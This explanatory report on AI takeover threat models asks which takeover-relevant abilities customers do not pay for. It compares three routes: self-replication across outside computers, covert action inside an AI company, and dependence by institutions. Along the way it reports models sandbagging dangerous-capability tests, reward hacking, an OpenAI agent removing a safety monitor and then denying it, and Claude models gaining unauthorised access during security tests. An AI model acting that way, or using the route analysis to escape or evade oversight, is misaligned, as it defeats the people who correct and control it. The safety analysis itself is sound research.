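# AI abilities that matter for a takeover but that customers do not pay for

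## What a takeover would require of an AI system

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over people's affairs that people did not grant and cannot take back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised this kind of concern long ago, and the subject now has its own threat models, experiments and company risk reports. Much of the debate concerns whether AI systems would be inclined to seize power. Whether they would be good at it is a separate question. AI companies train their systems mainly to do work that customers will pay for, and they repair the weaknesses that customers complain about. If a system loses track of its instructions halfway through a long job, for example, customers leave and the developer fixes the problem. Customers don't complain about weaknesses that matter only for a takeover, such as being bad at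 surviving on computers the system does not own, so these weaknesses might remain while everything else improves.

This section is about agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. An agent asked to arrange a conference trip, for example, searches for flights, compares them with the user's calendar, fills in the forms and pays.

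Agents get better at such jobs partly through reliability training, which comes after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Most of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best on checkable tasks, whose success a developer can verify easily. For example, a developer can check a repair to a faulty program by running a test. Advice on whether a firm should expand into Brazil can't be checked for several years, if at all. Developers have a strong commercial reason to continue this training. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, names reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents.

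Training of this sort helps to make a system's abilities uneven, so that it is far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. Researchers often call this jaggedness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, found for example that as of early 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in longer jobs.

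The unevenness of AI abilities alone shows very little about whether AI systems could take over. Miscounting objects would hardly hinder a takeover. Failing to recover from errors would hinder one badly, but it also drives customers away, so developers work on it. The hope that market forces will leave AI systems unable to take over therefore depends on weaknesses that would cripple a takeover but lose developers no sales. Abilities fall into several classes of demand, from those customers buy outright to those they would pay to be rid of. An ability's class is a separate question from how useful it would be in a takeover.

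### Ability, inclination and opportunity

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A takeover is the active, deliberate form of this. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control without any system working against them. Bengio and colleagues divide the problem into whether a system has the necessary abilities, whether it is inclined to use them that way, and whether it gets an opportunity to do so unobserved.

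An active loss of control requires three factors at once. The system must have sufficient abilities and an inclination to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Researchers call the first two "capability" and "propensity". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensities as what it tends to do in real use. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing can start new machines, while a customer-service chatbot with the same underlying model cannot.

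A takeover would require an AI system with both the ability and the inclination to carry it out, and a company careless enough to let it happen. If the system lacked the ability, people would be protected even if the other two conditions were met. This is why the idea of a lasting gap between the abilities customers pay for and those a takeover needs is attractive. In practice, the three requirements are hard to measure separately. Models in some experiments have scored below their real ability on tests of dangerous skills, so a low score may reflect inclination rather than a lack of ability.

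### Which abilities count

The safety report's table of relevant abilities has seven entries. The broadest is agentic capability, which covers acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using a wide range of tools, and reaching short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a system's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself. A system with situational awareness can obtain and use information about itself, the processes by which people can modify it, and its setting, such as whether it is being tested. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what people believe and want and how they reason. Persuasion is getting people to believe or do something, and deception is systematically producing false beliefs in them, including about the system's own aims. Oversight evasion is getting around monitoring or disabling it.

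The table's entries differ greatly in breadth. Agentic capability covers nearly everything a competent office worker does, while oversight evasion is a narrow skill. The table also defines deception and oversight evasion as behaviours, which mixes inclination back in with ability. It is openly a selection, and the comparable list in the Singapore Consensus adds earning or seizing money and computing power, conducting cyberattacks, and doing AI research. Neither list includes keeping power stations and chip factories running, which a system would have to do only if it needed to be self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself without any people.

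According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, there is no consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make those up, or at what level they become dangerous.

An ability is takeover-relevant if, on at least one route to a takeover, more of it would raise an AI system's chance of success while the system's other abilities, its inclinations and its opportunities stay the same. This definition is broad enough to include reading English, so two stricter notions are more useful. An ability is *needed* on a route if no system below some minimum level of it could complete that route, however good it was at everything else. It is *merely helpful* if the system could make up for the lack through another ability, more time, or a person who supplies what is missing. A burglar, for example, needs to be able to get through the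 door, but being able to drive is merely helpful if he could walk to the house instead.

A lasting gap in an AI system's abilities closes every route to a takeover that requires the missing ability, and no others. Suppose there are three routes. The gap rules out a takeover altogether only if all three require that ability and no fourth route exists that does without it. Several gaps together can also rule out a takeover, provided that every route requires at least one of the missing abilities. A gap in an ability that is merely helpful does not close any route, though it may slow a system down or lower its odds.

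The minimum levels of ability that a takeover requires also change. How stealthy an agent has to be depends on how well people watch it, so a company that cuts its monitoring lowers the requirement even if the agent stays the same.

### Three routes

Suppose first that an AI system copies itself to outside computers, keeps the copies running without human help, and builds up resources until people can no longer remove it. Together, the first two steps are called autonomous replication, which is the central ability in this scenario. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides it into exfiltration, which is getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) onto an external server, and adaptation to the new surroundings. The system also has to obtain money or computing power to run the copies.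 Skill at breaking into computers would help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

In a 2025 test by the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced in Bengio and colleagues' safety report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but their results on other parts of replication were more mixed. Both models are long out of date, so the result is better evidence of which parts are hard than of what current systems can do.

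An autonomous agent does not need the ability to exfiltrate itself if someone deliberately releases it or if its weights are free to download. But survival alone would not give it power, even with ten thousand copies running on rented servers. The system would still have to use its resources to gain control over people, and it is much less clear which abilities that requires.

When a system starts inside an AI company, the company already provides the computers and electricity and makes the copies. The system instead has to gain control of the company's models, computers or research while the staff believe that they are in charge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied one step towards this in a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report examined the risk of rogue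 deployments, meaning agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from outside use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from use within the company.

The inside route has two demanding requirements. The system must be good enough at AI research for the company to entrust it with important work, and it must act against the company's wishes without anyone stopping it. Developers very much want the research skill. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research and development, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Covert action has no obvious buyer. It may get easier anyway because developers, as the Singapore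 Consensus notes, increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and human staff may struggle to verify what the overseers are doing.

People may also hand over power themselves. A government department or a bank might give an AI system more and more decisions because it makes them well and competitors are doing the same, until after some years nobody on the staff can do the work without it. This is a passive loss of control. It becomes a takeover if the system deliberately uses that dependence to gain more power than people gave it, or to stop them from taking it back. For most of this path the system only needs to be useful, and it does not need to copy itself, break into other systems or pay for its own electricity.

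There is some evidence for the early stages in individuals. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, summarised in the safety report, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. These effects fall far short of a society that cannot reverse its decisions, and laws, rival systems or stubbornness could interrupt the process at many points.

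The requirements of the three routes compare roughly as follows.

| Ability | Spreading across outside computers | From inside an AI company | Through people's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans despite obstacles | needed | needed | needed |
| Autonomous replication | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Obtaining money and computing power | needed | not needed | not needed |
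| Breaking into computers | helpful; needed to get out if nobody releases the system | helpful | not needed |
| Acting covertly | helpful; needed to get out if nobody releases the system | needed | helpful, mainly late on |
| AI research | helpful | needed | not needed |
| Work good enough for people to rely on | helpful | needed | needed |
| Persuasion | helpful | helpful | helpful |

These entries are judgements, and several are debatable. An agent might be able to leave a careless company's computers without any hacking. A system that people depend on might need considerable persuasive skill once they began to have doubts.

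Still, the pattern is fairly robust. Autonomous replication, the standard example of a takeover ability with no market, is needed on only one of the three routes, so the other two would stay open even if AI systems never acquired it. Carrying out long plans despite obstacles is the only ability in the table that is needed on all three routes, and it is close to what agent companies sell. A narrower gap could exist within that ability, because running for months with nobody in charge is harder than finishing a long job for a client who answers questions. But the harder version matters most for copies scattered across outside computers. Inside a company, or in an institution that depends on the system, people keep it supplied with instructions, repairs and new tasks, and some of that help would also serve a takeover.

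### How good the evidence is

Experiments can test whether existing systems have these abilities, but the quality of those experiments is mixed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies covering eight properties that threat models connect with loss of control. Five of the properties are agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, situational awareness and strategic deception. The other three are self-preservation, reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere). These three are closer to inclinations than to abilities, although the researchers meant to concentrate on abilities.

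Some studies bear on more than one property, so there were 25 pairings of a study with a property to grade. Three authors independently rated each pairing for three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property or only something that resembles it, such as memory of published test questions. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold in real use. The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". One "insufficient" made a finding speculative. A finding with mostly "proceed with caution" ratings counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way it pointed, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings counted as highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then combined the findings for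 each property.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, and so was loss of control as a whole. The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so a weakly plausible risk may be likely or unlikely. The overall rating was not calculated from the eight individual ratings because, according to the paper, there is no validated model of how the properties combine.

The two exceptions, autonomous replication and situational awareness, bear directly on the routes to a takeover. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed. One found that models could copy themselves in an experimental setting, while the other tested component tasks and found that models fell short. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness weakly implausible, with three findings against it, two weakly in favour and one speculative. Yet according to the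 safety report, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Part of the explanation may be that recognising a test is only one component of situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues also worry that a model which seems to know its situation may only be recognising familiar material. They found this rating the most sensitive to how strictly the evidence is graded, ranging from highly implausible under strict grading to weakly plausible under generous grading. Generous grading would also raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible.

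The verdicts are also dated. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models in them date from mid-2025 or earlier, so by December 2026 the evidence was well over a year behind the systems in use. The assessment also leaves out passive and delegated losses of control, and therefore most of what happens on the route through dependence. No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity, and perhaps none responsibly could for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would require letting it try.

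### Why missing abilities carry so much weight

For now, the case that AI systems are safe depends heavily on what they cannot do. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

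METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed opinion about the company's reasoning rather than a new test of the models.

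If the reviewers are right, the lack of these abilities is reassuring only until models gain them. Anthropic says it could be caught off guard if models already have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or if the relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. Meanwhile, its developers are working to make the same models better at everything customers will pay for, including much of what a takeover would require.

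## When customers pay for an ability and when they do not

Suppose a developer releases a new version of an agent that is better at one thing and otherwise the same. Customers pay for that ability directly if they would notice the improvement and respond by paying more, buying more, or staying with a developer they would otherwise have left. An accountant, for example, soon notices when an agent stops dropping rows from spreadsheets.

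Customers who do not pay for an ability in the form that matters for a takeover may still pay for the same skill used under other conditions. For example, many firms want an agent that rents and sets up servers for them, though nobody wants one that rents servers for its own purposes. Customers do not pay at all for abilities that have no such counterpart. Developers also train models against some behavior, such as lying to the person who gave the instructions, because they or their customers want less of that behavior.

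The test takes one narrow ability at a time, and the answer can depend on whom the agent uses that ability on. The answer also holds only for the agents now on sale, because it can change when some other ability improves. Suppose an agent can keep track of its instructions for a month but makes a serious mistake every day. A customer would pay nothing extra for a second month of memory until the developer had dealt with the mistakes, and then might pay a lot.

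### How demand reaches a model

A complaint changes a model only after someone turns it into tasks that the model can practise. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a company that does this for financial work. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals, in which agents had to make the checks that a buyer makes before acquiring a company. One task was to edit a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The highest average score was 51%. Agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. Halluminate turns failures like these into simulated workplaces where models can practise, and sells them to AI companies. Its chief executive says that four of the top five American developers of closed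 models (models whose weights are not released) are paying customers.

The industry calls these simulated workplaces reinforcement-learning environments. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings it takes them in, such as an imitation of Excel. Each task adds an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region, and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result.

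OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers paid work more broadly. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for an invented person, and experts choose between the model's work and a human professional's. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model in January 2026 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. A developer can try to raise this kind of score knowing that it is close to what customers want. Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, but a higher score on those tests is a reason for concern.

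Most of what developers buy is ordinary programming and office work. Kourabi and Patel put the price of an imitation website at about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, and $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. Programming environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying defunct startups to turn their private code into tasks. Barber and Denain also found strong growth in office routines such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Investors expect this demand to continue; *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists people from inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among one environment company's backers.

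Total spending is harder to establish. In September 2025 the press reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, a figure that Barber and Denain repeat. OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The six largest Chinese developers spend about as much each year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which gives no separate figure for environments. These sums are small next to the cost of computing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026. But the choice of tasks determines what a model practises with that computing power.

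Most of these figures come from leaks, plans and people with something to sell. They also cover purchases better than what developers build themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this work in-house, and one reason is to keep their training priorities confidential. The purchases are therefore good evidence that developers train heavily for paid work, but much weaker evidence that they train only for that.

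### Why checkable tasks get most of the training

Customer demand only partly determines which tasks AI companies train models on. One founder told Barber and Denain that the companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Companies trained models on mathematics early because the answers are easy to mark, although few customers needed olympiad problems solved. One interviewee thought that maths training might be shrinking, and a founder said it carries over less well to other abilities.

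Easy marking matters because reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, and every attempt has to be marked. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance and 64 attempts, that is about 73%. With a 0.1% chance it is only about 6%, and most of the computing is wasted. A thousand tasks with 64 attempts each require 64,000 verdicts, which a program can easily provide but a panel of senior consultants could not.

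Customers want many things that a simple program cannot grade. For example, many fixes to a piece of software will pass its tests, but some are much better designed than others. Developers can partly solve this by having a second AI model grade the work against written criteria, but the model in training may learn to get high scores without doing the work. This is a form of reward hacking, which the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named as a top concern.

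An ability can therefore be worth a lot of money and still get little training, as with good advice on a five-year plan. Abilities that are easy to train but worth little to customers matter more for a takeover. Autonomous replication and making money would suit this kind of training quite well, because it is easy to check whether a program is running on a new machine or whether an account holds more money than it did yesterday. If developers don't train these abilities, it is probably because few customers want an agent to replicate or make money for itself.

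### Persuasion

Customers pay directly for persuasion when an agent uses it on other people, because a shop, for example, would soon notice if its chatbot closed more sales. When the agent is talking to the customers themselves, they usually want information or help and may resent a sales pitch. Persuasion also seems hard to train, because checking it requires people whose minds might change.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in Britain each talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points, measured against the final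 opinions of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Further training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, which they attributed to further training by OpenAI that they could not inspect. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

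The researchers also got round the problem of marking by using 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict which reply would do most to change a person's mind. The model in the conversation then produced at least 12 possible replies each time, and the predictor picked one. This added 2.3 points to the average effect of two models with freely available weights, which had started at 7.3 points. The smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar. With all the most effective settings combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

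The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Customers want a research assistant to come up with relevant facts quickly, so they pay for a good part of what makes a model persuasive, even if they never ask for persuasion. The overlap is imperfect because customers dislike errors, and 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. But the errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive.

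The participants were paid survey-takers with little at stake, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. The study is also weak evidence of how well a model could persuade a system administrator to hand over a password, which is a very different task from moving someone 16 points on a political question.

### Software flaws and lying to the operator

A bank would pay for an agent that found more of the flaws in its own software. The results are often easy to check, since a tester can watch the program crash. Intruders also need to find flaws, so a developer that trains this ability for defenders is training part of what an intruder needs. The lawful market for the rest of an intruder's work is smaller. Few firms have a use for an agent that can stay on somebody else's network unnoticed, apart from those that hire testers to break in and see whether the staff react.

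Developers train models not to lie to their operators. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed a new section under which a model must support people's efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and must report any evidence that oversight is compromised. A model also must not get around a restriction by delegating the work.

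Customers have their own reasons to want honest AI. An agent that claims to have run the tests when it hasn't will waste a day of somebody's work, and that person will complain. Nobody complains about a lie they haven't discovered, so commercial pressure is weakest against the most skilful deception. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully live up to its Model Spec. A week before it revised the Spec, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

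Training against deception also mainly makes a model less inclined to deceive. A model that has learned not to lie to its operator may still be quite capable of it, because explaining something honestly also requires a good idea of what the listener believes. And customers want models to keep some secrets from other people. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate the price of a house does not want it to reveal the most he would pay.

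### Who else wants these abilities

Armed forces and intelligence services badly want some abilities that ordinary customers do not pay for. An army needs machines that keep working after the enemy has cut their communications, which matters little to an office that uses AI to sort invoices. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that military competition could push governments into adopting autonomous weapons and robots before adequate safeguards exist. Intelligence services have long wanted to break into computers undetected, and would presumably pay for an AI system that was better at it.

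Forethought is most concerned about people who might use AI to seize power for themselves, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Such a person might want AI systems that appear to serve the law but secretly serve him. He would be asking for systems that deceive nearly everyone who operates them, which is close to what OpenAI tries to train out of its models. If the systems also had aims of their own, they might later take power from him. Forethought argues from people's incentives and presents no evidence that anyone has ordered such a system. It also assumes AI far more capable than what existed in 2025.

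Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, though systematic data on how often this happens are scarce. They also cite AI companies' findings that state-linked groups use it in cyber operations. Criminals mostly use models trained by others, and a large developer has little reason to train for their needs. But criminals can adapt a model whose weights are free to download. Hackenburg told the University of Oxford (2025) that further training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive commercial ones.

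Developers also use their own models, so a company would have good reason to train them to do AI research even if no outside customer paid for it. According to Kourabi and Patel, all the leading AI companies want AI systems to do AI research, and OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Google DeepMind's researchers have shown particular interest in environments for machine-learning work. Barber and Denain mention AI research as a field in which developers know enough to build environments themselves.

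Training an ability that nobody buys does not have to be expensive. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. The task itself usually costs another $200 to $2,000, so a thousand tasks would cost between $2.6 million and $4.4 million, not counting staff. OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026 is several thousand times larger. This is a rough estimate based on ordinary work. Tasks that take weeks to attempt would cost far more, and a thousand tasks might be too few. Still, a government or a determined executive with a capable model to start from could afford it.

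### The test applied

In the table below, "customers" means ordinary firms and individuals, except that developers count as customers for AI research. An entry is disputed if there is a serious case for putting the ability in a different class. One disputed ability is recognising a test. Customers want an agent to understand its surroundings, and this may also let it notice when its developer is testing it, but customers gain nothing when it does. OpenAI would prefer that noticing a test made no difference. Mowshowitz reports that, under its new Spec, a model should normally treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test.

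| Ability | Outcome | Disputed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a long job without errors | paid for directly | no | Customers notice the failures and complain |
| Finding flaws in software | paid for directly | no | Defenders want it for their own systems |
| Persuading other people on a customer's behalf | paid for directly | yes | Sellers want it, but OpenAI also wants its models to support people's own choices |
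| AI research | paid for directly | yes | The main buyers are the developers themselves, so it may bring in little revenue |
| Running for months with nobody in charge | paid for in a different form | yes | Customers want long jobs done, but most can answer an agent's questions |
| Obtaining money and computing power for itself | paid for in a different form | no | Customers want an agent to earn money and rent servers for them |
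| Copying itself to new computers and keeping the copies running | not paid for | yes | Firms do pay for setting up and maintaining servers, which covers some of the steps |
| Staying unnoticed on other people's computers | not paid for | yes | Security testers buy a little of it; intelligence services and criminals want much more |
| Recognising a test | not paid for | yes | It may come with an understanding of the surroundings, which customers do want |
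| Deceiving its operator | trained against | no | Customers and developers both want less of it, though a would-be usurper might want more |
| Resisting correction or shutdown | trained against | yes | An army may want machines that the enemy cannot shut down |

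## Working for months without supervision

People who say an agent can work for months may mean any of three things. *Task length* is the time a skilled person would need for the same job. *Running time* is how long the agent takes. *Unattended time* is the calendar time that passes while nobody checks the agent's work, answers its questions or repairs what it has broken. The best-known measures of AI progress use task length, but a system that had escaped human control would have to cope with unattended time.

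The three can differ widely. On Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, Claude Opus 4.7 finished a job that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The agent took 14 hours, which is also the longest it could have gone unattended. Running time can even fall as agents improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that checks a mailbox once a day can also go unattended for a year while doing almost nothing.

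### What unattended time adds

Suppose a small charity puts an agent in charge of its website and then forgets about it for six months. The agent needs a memory that outlasts any one session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long job the agent writes notes and later works from them. If it wrongly notes that a bill is paid, later decisions will be based on that mistake. It therefore has to notice its own errors, including those that set off no alarm, such as a backup that stopped in March. It also has to recover from them, which is harder if files have already been lost.

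The agent also has to keep to its goal while circumstances change. By October, a sensible employee who had been told to promote the charity's summer appeal would ask about the winter one, but an agent might keep advertising the closed appeal. Other problems come from outside. The payment card expires, or the hosting company sends a security code to a phone the agent doesn't have. A letter claims that a photograph on the site infringes copyright, and the agent can't tell whether the letter is genuine.

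Long tasks involve some of this too. A typical METR task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So agents that can handle longer tasks are probably also better at noticing and recovering from errors. There is much less reason to expect them to have improved at dealing with expired cards and dubious letters, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

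### How METR measures task length

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. An agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

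Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. If *t* is the task length, *H* the horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls off, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

When *t* equals *H*, this is one half for any value of *b*. METR also reports the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can act alone. It also points out that the professionals start each task without already knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

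In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Shortly afterwards, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too conservative.

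But Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model passes most of those, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, and small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but barely changed older models' horizons. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

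The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. Each doubling may also not be an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time. Some of the growth in horizons while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range therefore required little improvement in ability. The finding gives no reason to expect a slowdown at longer lengths, though it rests on the same small number of long tasks.

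METR responded to these problems by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will agree to spend a month on a test.

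### The arithmetic of a three-month job

A common way to extend these figures to longer jobs is to assume a constant failure rate, so that the agent is equally likely to ruin the job in any hour. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then 0.5^(*t*/*H*), where *H* is the agent's horizon, because each additional horizon's worth of work halves it. With a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR trusted on its old task set, the chance of finishing a 480-hour job (three months at 40 hours a week) is 0.5^30, or about one in a billion. To have an even chance, the agent would need a horizon 30 times as long, which is about five doublings away, or 34 months at seven months each.

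The wait is much shorter with the November figures. If the horizon is 40 hours, the chance of finishing the job is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096. An even chance requires a 480-hour horizon, which is about 3.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 13 months, until the end of 2027. That chance may still be too low for a plan that can be tried only once. A 90% chance would require a horizon of about 3,160 hours, which would take about 23 months at the same pace.

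Better error recovery could change the result faster than this. An agent with a 40-hour horizon makes one ruinous mistake every 58 hours on average, or about eight during the three-month job. It may make many more that it already repairs. If it learned to catch and repair nine in ten of these ruinous mistakes, its horizon would become ten times as long.

| Horizon now | Chance of finishing 480 hours | If it also repaired 9 in 10 ruinous mistakes | If it repaired 99 in 100 |
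|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | about 1 in a billion | 12.5% | 81% |
| 40 hours | 1 in 4,096 | 44% | 92% |
| 480 hours | 50% | 93% | 99% |

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending all the money to the wrong account. If a fifth of the ruinous mistakes were irreparable, perfect recovery from the rest would make the horizon only five times as long, and the agent with a 40-hour horizon would finish 19% of the time. An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can recover, and it may fail to notice if it misjudges its own work.

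The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. If failures were random accidents, nearly every task would have had a mixture of successes and failures. Success seems to have depended largely on what the task required.

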